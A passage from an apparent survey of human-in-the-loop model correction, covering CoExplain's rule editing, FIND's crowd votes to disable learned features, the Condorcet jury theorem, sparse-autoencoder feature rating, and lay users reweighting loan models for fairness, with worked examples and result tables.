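FROTE did better than the soft setting in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model, although Alkan and colleagues write that it did better on all datasets. With a random forest on the income data, the soft setting gained three times as much as FROTE. The test also favoured FROTE, because random alterations can produce rules far removed from what the model does, and Daly and colleagues had already found that the soft setting struggles with such rules. Lowering an age limit by four years is a much smaller change.

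When a rule covers a case, the score also counts the rule's decision as the correct answer. The score therefore measures how closely a model follows the user's rules, regardless of whether those rules are sensible.

Some evidence comes from real people, but it mostly concerns whether they understand and like rules. *AIMEE* (2023) reports two studies, with 23 participants in total, of a tool that lets developers explore and edit models through rules. Participants interpreted the rules correctly and described both benefits and drawbacks. In a tic-tac-toe study that Teso and colleagues describe, people were more satisfied with a program when they could add, edit and remove its rules.

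### Person and system edit the same rules

In the earlier methods, the user writes a rule and the system carries it out. Chen and colleagues' tool, CoExplain, also suggests improvements to the user's rules. It shows the rules as a flowchart, in which each box contains one condition and leads to another box or to a decision.

The model behind the flowchart is a neural network. To let people read it, CoExplain trains a small decision tree to imitate the network's outputs. In the study, these trees agreed with the network in about 97% of cases.

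When the user writes a new flowchart, CoExplain turns it into a network with the same structure. Each condition becomes a pair of units, one of which is close to 1 when the condition holds and the other when it fails. The threshold is a number inside these units, so training can adjust it. Another unit joins two conditions with values *p* and *q* by computing

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1).

The result is 1 if "age > 26" and "income > 50,000" both have the value 1, and 0 if either is 0. The user's rules are now the model, at least until training changes it, whereas Overlay's rules only described a model that also depended on loans.

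The user can then ask for two kinds of help. CoExplain can adjust just the thresholds, and the user can lock any that should stay as they are. Or it can reorganise the whole flowchart, in which case training tries to minimise

errors on the data + *a* × disagreement with the user's decisions + *b* × difference from the user's flowchart.

The last term is based on the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one flowchart into the other. The user sets *a* and *b* with two sliders. CoExplain shows its version next to the user's, with a list of the changes, and the user can accept all or some of them.

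Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 people at a university, most of them without a technical background. Fifteen could only read the model's rules, 14 edited rules by hand and 14 used CoExplain. All worked with datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease. To create a mismatch between the participants and the model, they split each dataset in two, for example by sex for incomes. They trained the original model on one part and gave the participants a "guideline" rule based on the other.

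The table gives averages. The first three rows show how often participants correctly guessed the model's decision while looking at its rules.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, incomes | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| Correct guesses, house prices | 62% | 90% | 88% |
| Correct guesses, heart disease | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the original model's part of the data | 79% | 60% | 70% |
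| Accuracy on the guideline's part of the data | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Changes separating the rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues take the better guesses as a sign that editing helps people understand a model. But the editors were guessing the decisions of rules they had largely written themselves, which is easier than understanding a model that someone else has trained. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it". The study's design also partly explains the better match with the guideline, because the editors started from the guideline and the read-only model had never seen that part of the data.

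Accuracy on the original data is more informative. Editing by hand lowered it by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on whether the user knows something that is missing from the data. Most of the 14 people in the earlier study preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline rule was more accurate.

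Chen and colleagues also estimate that labelling would take longer than editing. On heart disease, a model needed 148 labelled cases to match the CoExplain group, which would take about 16 minutes to label, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. But the simulated labels came from the guideline rule, which the editors could read, so the comparison mainly shows that copying a rule is quicker than conveying it through examples.

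Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's changes. Some had good reasons. For example, a pharmacy student accepted a threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Others accepted changes without being convinced. One participant wanted age to count towards house prices, but CoExplain kept removing it, and the participant decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see".

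## FIND: ten workers vote on which learned features to switch off

In *FIND* ("Feature Investigation and Disabling"), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) put the features learned by a neural network to a vote. Unlike "age", these features have no names with a plain meaning, so the team turned each one into a picture of the phrases it responds to and asked ten online workers what the picture was about. If the majority's answer did not fit the way the model used the feature, the team switched it off.

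### A picture of each feature

The text classifiers in the study were small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Each feature comes from a filter that slides along the text and scores every phrase of a fixed length. Ten filters cover two words at a time, ten cover three and ten cover four. A filter's highest score in the text becomes the value of its feature. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features, as in the loan example, with a separate set of weights for each class (each possible answer, such as "surgeon" or "nurse").

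FIND shows what a feature responds to by collecting, from every training text, the phrase that set the feature's value. It displays these phrases as a word cloud, with higher-scoring phrases in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". EluciDebug's word clouds each explained a single message, while FIND's describe a feature across the whole training set. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues chose this approach to avoid corrections that fix single predictions but make the model worse.

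### From votes to a mask

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One classifier decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse. The workers looked at the word cloud for each of its features and answered "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either". FIND switched a feature off if the majority answer differed from the class that the feature's weights supported.

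The original classifier computes

**p** = softmax(**Wf** + **b**).

Here **f** is the list of feature values, and **W** is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each feature. **b** adds a constant to each class's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. FIND adds a second table, **Q**, of the same shape as **W**:

**p** = softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**)**f** + **b**).

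The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by the number in the same position in **Q**. At first **Q** contains only ones, which leave the weights unchanged. FIND switches off a feature by filling its column of **Q** with zeros.

Suppose a classifier has three features and both constants are zero. The last column gives the feature values for a female surgeon's biography.

| Phrases in the word cloud | Weight for surgeon | Weight for nurse | Value in this biography |
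|---|---|---|---|
| "performs surgery", "surgical team" | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "she is", "her career" | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "nursing degree", "nursing students" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score for "surgeon" is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the score for "nurse" is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the classifier predicts "nurse" with 62% confidence. Most workers answer "it could be either" for the second cloud, but its weights support "nurse", so FIND masks it. The "nurse" score drops to 0, and the classifier now predicts "surgeon" with 73% confidence.

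Finally, FIND retrains the last layer on the original training data, keeping the filters and mask fixed. A masked feature stays off because its new weight is still multiplied by zero, but the other features' weights can change to fit the same biased data.

### Can workers tell useful features from useless ones?

In the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues checked this before any vote. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews and 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. For the restaurant reviews, workers said whether a cloud was mostly or partially positive, mostly or partially negative, or neither. Each answer gave the feature a score from −2 to 2, depending on how well it agreed with the weights. The researchers ranked the features by average score, divided them into a top, middle and bottom ten, and switched off one or two of these groups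 at a time. The table shows the resulting macro F1. These and all later FIND results are averages over three training runs.

| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.705 | 0.754 |
| Top and bottom | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Top and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |

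The workers' ranking clearly tracked how much the classifiers depended on each group of features. The evidence that removing the worst features helps is much weaker. The gain on restaurant reviews was 0.011, far smaller than the variation between training runs, and the product classifier got slightly worse.

The ranking also failed for a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word in both directions. On restaurant reviews, switching off its top ten features barely changed the score (0.799 to 0.798), while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds misrepresented these features, which would have misled even careful workers.

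### The vote reduces one bias and increases another

The aim of the second experiment was to remove gender bias. The surgeon-or-nurse classifier often misclassified female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons. Workers had firm instructions not to treat gender-related terms as a sign of either occupation.

The study used two measures of bias. The false positive equality difference (FPED) covers surgeons mistaken for nurses. It compares the overall rate of this mistake with the rate for texts with male terms and the rate for texts with female terms, then adds the two absolute differences. If the overall rate is 10%, the rate for men 2% and the rate for women 25%, FPED is 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for nurses mistaken for surgeons. A score of zero means the mistake is equally common for both sexes.

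A second classifier detected abusive posts but tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. For this task, FPED concerns harmless texts labelled abusive, and FNED concerns abusive texts that the classifier missed.

| | Features switched off, of 30 | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation: original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Occupation: majority vote | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
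| Occupation: one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse: original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse: majority vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse: one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For occupations, the vote reduced one measure of bias by a third and the other by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. Some of the remaining bias probably came from features that mixed gender with occupation, such as those responding to "his surgical expertise" or "she supervises nursing students". Most workers assigned the word clouds for these features to an occupation, so the features stayed on. The researchers then had one annotator review the clouds again and switch off every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender term, whatever else they contained. This reduced the bias further.

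In abuse detection, the vote made the bias worse, which the researchers had not expected. The same happened on a second collection of comments. Many of the features kept after the vote combined abuse with gender, as in "these girls are terrible", which explains why the bias persisted but not why it grew. It may have grown because retraining the last layer without the 12 removed features gave more weight to the remaining ones that mention women. The experiment did not test the effect of retraining separately.

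The annotator's stricter rule brought both measures slightly below their starting values, by about as much as they vary between training runs. But it switched off features that also detected real abuse. F1 on the abusive class alone fell from 0.682 to 0.614, so the classifier became fairer mainly by classifying abuse less accurately.

### Features that only work on the old data

The third experiment used texts from sources outside the classifiers' training data. One classifier had learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in online discussion groups. Many of its atheism features responded to people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which are useless for recognising atheism anywhere else.

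The vote switched off 14.33 features on average. On held-out posts from the same groups, macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828. On a collection of web pages about the same two subjects, it rose from 0.731 to 0.799, so testing only on the held-out posts would have made the workers' changes look harmful.

The effect was much smaller for a classifier trained on reviews of clothes, where the vote removed only six features. One of them responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music. Most of this classifier's features already related to the reviewer's opinion, so the workers had little to fix.

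### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The usual argument for asking ten people instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that each of *n* voters independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is correct is the sum of

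C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* larger than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

| Number of voters | Majority correct if *p* = 0.7 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong, and a single voter would do better. This is because adding two voters can change the result only if the majority led by one vote and both new voters oppose it. When each voter is more often right than wrong, such a change corrects a wrong majority more often than it overturns a right one.

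*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Condorcet jury theorem: voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and choose between exactly two options. FIND gave workers three options, although a feature could only be kept or switched off. Competence matters more here, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that nobody should apply the theorem without evidence that the voters are competent. FIND's first experiment provides this evidence for word clouds about restaurants. The religion task probably met the condition too, since it takes no expertise to see that "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism, and workers who make mistakes will make them on different word clouds.

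The margin of a vote also carries information. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of *d* votes is right:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*).

If each worker votes correctly with probability *p* = 0.7, a 6–4 majority among ten workers is right 84% of the time and a 9–1 majority 99.9% of the time. FIND's majority rule treats both results alike. Asking more workers about the close votes would be a cheap improvement.

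This formula takes both answers to be equally likely before the vote. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, studied a task where they are not. Workers marked which images showed a concept, such as a lizard, and made mistakes about 13% of the time. If only 1% of the images show a lizard and two workers out of two say they see one, the chance that they are right is

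(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%.

Two "yes" votes out of two are thus more likely to be wrong than right, and a third raises the chance that they are right to 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues used this calculation to pool the ratings, with another model's guess about each image as the starting probability. This took about a fifth as many ratings as averaging or majority voting to reach the same accuracy. But this method, too, assumes that workers err at random.

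### Mistakes that voters share

Workers who look at the same cloud and read the same instructions may make the same mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of the clouds are easy, and each worker judges them correctly with probability 0.9. The rest are misleading, and each worker judges them correctly with probability 0.1. On average, a worker is right 70% of the time, as in the table above. But a majority of nine is right on nearly all the easy clouds and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 90% if the workers' errors were independent, and it would stay at 75% even with a thousand workers.

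*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, a larger group still gets closer to the truth, only more slowly. When the correlation between two voters is *γ*, the share of correct votes in a group of *n* varies as much as it would among

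*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the example with the misleading clouds the correlation is 0.57, which makes nine voters worth 1.6. The correlation alone does not determine how often the majority is right, however. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes, groups with the same correlations can differ greatly in accuracy.

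The wording of the question may have caused such a shared mistake in FIND. A worker who sees "his surgical expertise" and has just read that gender terms should not count will ignore "his" and answer "surgeon". This answer is correct, but the researchers wanted to know whether the feature would carry gender bias into the classifier, and they did not ask the workers about this. All ten workers could answer correctly and still keep a feature that the researchers wanted to remove. In the religion task, a correct answer also served the researchers' purpose, because a word cloud full of names belongs to neither class.

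The comparison therefore does not show that one annotator judged better than ten workers, because the annotator followed a different rule that the workers were not given. That rule required little judgement, since a program with a list of gender terms could apply most of it. The workers did not vote on the harder question of whether reducing bias was worth missing more abuse.

### From 30 features to thousands

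A classifier with 30 features needs 300 answers from ten workers. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 features before its last layer, so it would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off larger components of such models instead. They also warn that one feature may respond to both useful and harmful patterns, in which case neither keeping it nor switching it off is right.

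Researchers now often deal with mixed features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity inside a model into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature should ideally stand for one concept, but there are far more of them to inspect. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) turned the 768 numbers inside a news classifier into 6,144 features, eight of which are active for any one word or piece of a word. They consider it impractical to look at all the features, so their tool ranks them, for example by how often the classifier is wrong about the articles that activate them. Five doctoral students each explored the classifier with the tool for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful, but some features made no sense to them.

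### Rating features without changing the model

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, began in 2023 as a game. Players saw the texts that most strongly activated one neuron (a single unit of the network) and voted for an explanation or wrote their own. Some early players worried that seeing other people's explanations first would bias them, which would also make their votes less independent. Johnny Lin, the site's creator, replied that hiding the explanations would lead to duplicates. If "banana" and "bananas" split the vote, a worse explanation could win.

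The site has since become a research tool with over 50 million searchable features. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), users can still add explanations and vote on them, and researchers may receive these contributions as data. The votes do not alter the models. Language models also write explanations for the site, such as GPT-4o mini's description of one feature as "references to voting and ratings in the context of products or events". In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model also rates whether a feature responds to one clear thing, based on an explanation and sample texts.

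Other recent studies use people's ratings as measurements. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, looked at five snippets of text at a time, four of which activated a given feature, and tried to pick out the fifth. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, where guessing would give 20%. On a smaller set of features, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Each question had a known answer, unlike FIND's, so raters could be checked against the answers as well as against each other. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated explanations without seeing each other's ratings, which protects against copying but not against shared assumptions.

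Some of this work is meant to make human raters unnecessary. In *C²R* (2026), three people judged 30 features, and GPT-5 mini matched their answers 97.3% of the time, so the researchers used the model as the judge from then on.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) want to bring people back into the process of explaining features, because language models now both write and grade the explanations. Their system covers 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Three language models explain each feature independently, and the system shows how closely their explanations agree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, so they add three tests of how well an explanation separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. An expert then labels a small number of features by hand, for instance as well explained or as responding to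 no coherent pattern, and a classifier extends these labels to the rest. This saves the expert from labelling every feature, but the expert's mistakes can spread to thousands of features that nobody looks at. The labels are meant to guide later repairs, which the paper does not cover.

None of these ratings changed the model they were about. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise used their ratings only to find out which method explains image models best.

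### Researchers who switch features off themselves

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduces SHIFT, the closest successor to FIND for language models. SHIFT also has people inspect features and switch off the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. Testing on similar data could not have shown whether the classifier had learned about occupation or gender.

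To avoid inspecting every feature, the researchers narrowed the set to 67 by estimating how much each one contributed to the classifier's answers. They inspected these themselves and judged 55 irrelevant to the occupation. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how well the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no connection.

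| | Occupation | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the same one-sided biographies still helped, perhaps because so little information about gender was left for the classifier to pick up. In FIND's abuse task, by contrast, many of the features kept after the vote still contained information about gender. Marks and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable various features were, but did not use those ratings to choose the 55 features.

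*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the exercise with a faster way of finding the important features. The researchers looked for gender-related features by hand and set them to zero, whereas Marks and colleagues had asked only whether each feature was relevant to the task, which does not require knowing the bias in advance. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge in SHIFT with an automatic procedure, so that the method can be used to test how good an autoencoder is.

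## Loan decisions: lay users reset feature weights and their changes are pooled

In two projects on loans, lay users looked at individual applicants, judged whether a model had treated each one fairly, and adjusted the feature weights themselves. The researchers then pooled the users' changes and checked whether the model had become fairer. FIND's workers, by contrast, judged features without seeing how those features affected anyone.

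### Averaging people's weights in a simple model

*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype based on EluciDebug's principles. Its model was a weighted sum of 26 features, trained on a lender's past decisions. The model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. The ratio was 0.854 in the lender's own decisions, so training had widened the gap. US law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

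The 388 participants had 20 minutes to look through 300 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and change feature weights by dragging bars. The instructions did not mention nationality, and the prototype did not show what a change would do. Of the participants, 230 changed weights, on about four applications each. The researchers then averaged the weights proposed for each application and recalculated the decision. Applications that nobody had edited kept the original weights, so two applicants could be judged by different weights.

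With these averages, the ratio rose to 0.814. The researchers also tried each person's average weights separately. The ratio rose for 115 people, to an average of 0.91, and fell for the other 115, to an average of 0.63. Random changes might also help about half the time, although here the gains were larger than the losses. The spread of the figures implies that some of the ratios that rose went above 1, so those models favoured foreigners.

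The people who raised the ratio and those who lowered it did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ in the weights they gave to the applicant's credit risk level, the type of loan and whether the applicant had a joint mortgage. Evidently a person can change how a model treats foreigners by adjusting features other than nationality.

### Why gender can keep its influence without a weight

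A proxy is a feature that carries much of the same information as another feature. Suppose a lender used to approve 80 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, regardless of their working hours. Most of the women worked part-time and most of the men full-time. A model trained on these decisions approves an applicant if the lender approved more than half of similar people. If the model can use gender, it approves all men and refuses all women.

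A user now sets the weight of gender to zero, and the lender retrains the model with working hours as the only remaining feature:

| Working hours | Men | Women | Approved in the past | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 80 | 20 | 64 + 8 = 72 of 100 | approves |
| Part-time | 20 | 80 | 16 + 32 = 48 of 100 | refuses |

The new model approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Working hours had not affected the lender's decisions, but the model now uses them as a proxy for gender. If the user had merely lowered the weight of gender, the model could have used both gender and working hours.

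Without retraining, the weight on working hours would stay the same, but training may already have divided gender's influence between the two features. Real credit data contain such links too. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) note in *I think this is fair* that an applicant's status as a foreign worker can indirectly reveal race.

### Three ways to use the same feedback

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues applied the same idea to a more complicated model and public data. The model used 49 features to predict whether an applicant would have difficulty repaying a loan. They trained it on 70,000 past cases and held out another 30,000.

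In study 1, 58 lay users saw the model's decisions on 1,000 new applications. They had 20 minutes to mark as many as they liked as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also proposed new feature weights. They did not see what their feedback did to the model. The researchers tried three ways of using it:

- **All labels.** If a person called a decision unfair, the application went into the training data with the opposite decision. If the person called it fair, it went in with the model's decision unchanged.
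- **Only "unfair" labels.** The researchers ignored the "fair" marks, on the theory that people may find it easier to recognise unfair decisions.
- **Labels with weights.** This method used only feedback that included both a label and new weights.

Suppose the model refused an applicant. Ana calls this unfair and lowers the weight of gender. Ben calls it fair and Carla calls it unfair, but neither changes a weight. The first method adds two copies of the application labelled "approve" and one labelled "refuse". The second adds only the two "approve" copies, and the third adds Ana's copy and uses her weights.

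The copies work much like votes. With all labels, the retrained model leans towards approval by two to one. With only the "unfair" labels, a single objection counts even if fifty people thought the decision was fair, because their labels are left out.

For each method, Taka and colleagues trained one pooled model on everyone's feedback and a separate model for each person. They retrained Ana's personal model after each of her marks, using no one else's feedback. Because a few marks would have little effect among 70,000 old cases, they weighted the examples so that the feedback and the old data contributed equally.

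### What moving a weight does in XGBoost

The bars in this prototype looked like those in the earlier one, but the underlying model worked differently. Taka and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by conditions such as "income above 40,000", and each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. The model therefore has no single number for how strongly income counts.

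The researchers entered people's weights into XGBoost's feature_weights setting. According to XGBoost's documentation, this sets each feature's probability of being selected during column sampling, which limits a tree to a random subset of the features when it chooses a condition. In XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling*, for example, two of the ten features are available for each condition, and features with higher weights are available more often.

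If gender is one of five features with equal weights, and the program draws one feature for each condition, it draws gender 20% of the time. If a user halves the weight of gender, this falls to 0.5/4.5, or 11%. But when the program draws gender, it can still use any difference between men and women it finds in the data.

Raising the weight of income gives the program more chances to use income, but the training data still determine how much income affects the decision and in which direction. A user who moves the bar up probably wants income to make more difference. The setting has also confused programmers. In the XGBoost forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, one user asked how to make sure that certain features always had non-zero coefficients and was told that decision trees have no coefficients.

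Column sampling is also off by default. With it off, every feature is available for every condition, and the weights should make no difference. Taka and colleagues do not report whether they turned it on or explain how they combined 49 people's weights into the single list that XGBoost takes for each training run. Their results with weights differ from those with labels alone, but in study 1 the two methods also used different sets of marked applications, so the effect of moving the bars is unclear. In Nakao and colleagues' weighted sum, by contrast, the bars showed the numbers that the model used.

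### Measuring the gap between groups

Taka and colleagues measured fairness for gender, marital status and age, which they treated as protected features, meaning those covered by anti-discrimination law. Three of their measures can be worked out from a small example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
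| Approved overall | 80 of 100 (80%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

The **demographic parity ratio** is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. Here it is 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775.

The **equal opportunity difference** is the gap between two groups' approval rates among people who would repay, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The **average odds difference** is the mean of that gap and the corresponding gap among people who would not repay. Here it is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15, and 0 is again ideal.

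These measures can give conflicting results. If 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, a model that approved exactly those people would have no gap on either of the two difference measures. But its demographic parity ratio would be 60/80 = 0.75, low enough to suggest discrimination.

### Small gains for the pooled model

The table shows how the pooled models in study 1 performed on the held-out cases. Higher is better for accuracy and the parity ratio, and lower is better for the two differences.

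| | Before | All labels | Only "unfair" labels | Labels with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Gender: parity ratio | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gender: equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gender: average odds difference | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Marital status: parity ratio | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Marital status: equal opportunity difference | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
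| Marital status: average odds difference | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Age: parity ratio | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Age: equal opportunity difference | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Age: average odds difference | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Using only the "unfair" labels reduced accuracy the most, adding about 490 wrong predictions among the 30,000 held-out cases. It also produced the largest fairness gains for marital status. The three methods barely differed on gender and age. The parity ratio and the equal opportunity difference improved for every feature under every method, but mostly too little to bring the model close to equal treatment. The parity ratio for age was still only 0.47.

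Other measures got worse. One is the gap between groups in how often approved applicants repay. For gender, this gap widened under all three methods but stayed small, rising from 0.02 to at most 0.03.

Some of the gains might have appeared even if people had marked applications at random. Random labels weaken the patterns a model has learned, which lowers its accuracy and can shrink the gaps between groups. Taka and colleagues did not compare people's feedback with random labels, so the table cannot show how much of the change came from the participants' judgement.

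### One model per person

The personal models varied more. Their fairness swung with each new mark, so Taka and colleagues reported a running average over all the versions of a person's model. One participant, whose results they show as an example, marked only six applications.

With the "unfair" labels, about a quarter of the participants lowered the parity ratio for gender. Many of them also lowered it for marital status or age. But almost all participants improved the average odds difference for gender, so some people's feedback made the model fairer by one measure and less fair by the other. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain who improved either measure.

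The weights people proposed give a better idea of what they wanted. These are the ten features that most people changed:

| Feature | People who changed it | Average change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 39 | −63% |
| Gender | 28 | −73% |
| Income type | 27 | +113% |
| Years in current job | 25 | +105% |
| Highest education level | 24 | −52% |
| Housing situation | 24 | +166% |
| Owns property | 23 | +283% |
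| Age | 23 | +63% |
| Income | 22 | +313% |
| Marital status | 22 | +134% |

The averages are skewed toward increases, because a weight can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. Still, many people seem to have wanted the model to give more weight to whether applicants could afford the loan, and less to their gender or whether they owned a car. On average, users also raised the weights of age and marital status, two of the features the researchers were trying to protect.

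These wishes can conflict with the parity ratio even if nobody wants to disadvantage women. If women in the data earn less than men, a model that relies more on income may approve fewer women.

### Study 2: people see the effect of their changes

Taka and colleagues described participants in study 1 as "flying blind" because they could not see the effects of their changes. In study 2, 66 people saw 100 applications and could mark decisions as unfair, change weights, or both. The program immediately retrained each person's model and showed its new accuracy, parity ratio and average odds difference. Participants could undo their last change.

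The researchers later pooled everyone's feedback:

| | Before | Only "unfair" labels | "Unfair" labels with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender: parity ratio | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gender: average odds difference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Marital status: parity ratio | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Marital status: average odds difference | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Age: parity ratio | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
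| Age: average odds difference | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Fairness improved for marital status with the labels alone, but it worsened for gender and age on both measures. Taka and colleagues say the gender results can still be considered fair because the parity ratio stayed above 0.8. The ratio did stay above 0.8 with the labels, but it fell to 0.78 with the weights.

Seeing the effect of their changes therefore did not clearly help people make the pooled model fairer. It may still have helped compared with seeing nothing, but study 2 had no group without this information to test that. The results of study 2 are also not directly comparable with those of study 1, because the model in study 2 had different training data and was fairer to begin with.

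Participants also saw their own model, not the pooled one. The average odds difference for age improved by 5–7% on average in the personal models but worsened by 13–24% in the pooled models. A participant could therefore have seen this gap shrink on the screen while contributing to a pooled model in which it grew. Taka and colleagues did not randomise the order of the applications, so many people judged the same ones, and their repeated marks may have given those few too much influence.

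When asked how they had checked fairness, 36 participants mentioned the parity ratio and 29 the average odds difference, while 35 said they had looked through applications and judged intuitively. Seventeen complained of too much information or too little time. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

More time may not be enough if people misunderstand the measures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a tool that showed four fairness measures for a program recommending job vacancies. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But the median score on a test of how the tool worked was only 43%, compared with 40% before participants used it for the tasks. How well they thought they understood the tool depended more on their earlier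 familiarity with such measures than on their test scores. People can apparently find a disadvantaged group without understanding the measures well, but they may need that understanding to judge whether a change in a measure is worth its drawbacks.

### Who decides that feedback is bad?

Nakao and colleagues conclude from their even split that "not all end-users give good feedback". Taka and colleagues also call some feedback "poor", and suggest ignoring people who consistently give it or leaving out particular changes. Both groups admit that whether feedback counts as good depends on the fairness measure, and they had turned to lay users partly because experts could not agree on one. Nakao and colleagues describe their prototype's lack of a fairness measure as an advantage, but they then use one to evaluate people's changes.

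Discarding all feedback that lowered the parity ratio would defeat the purpose of asking users, because the researchers would learn little about people who disagree with that measure. They could have trained the model to raise the ratio directly, without collecting feedback.

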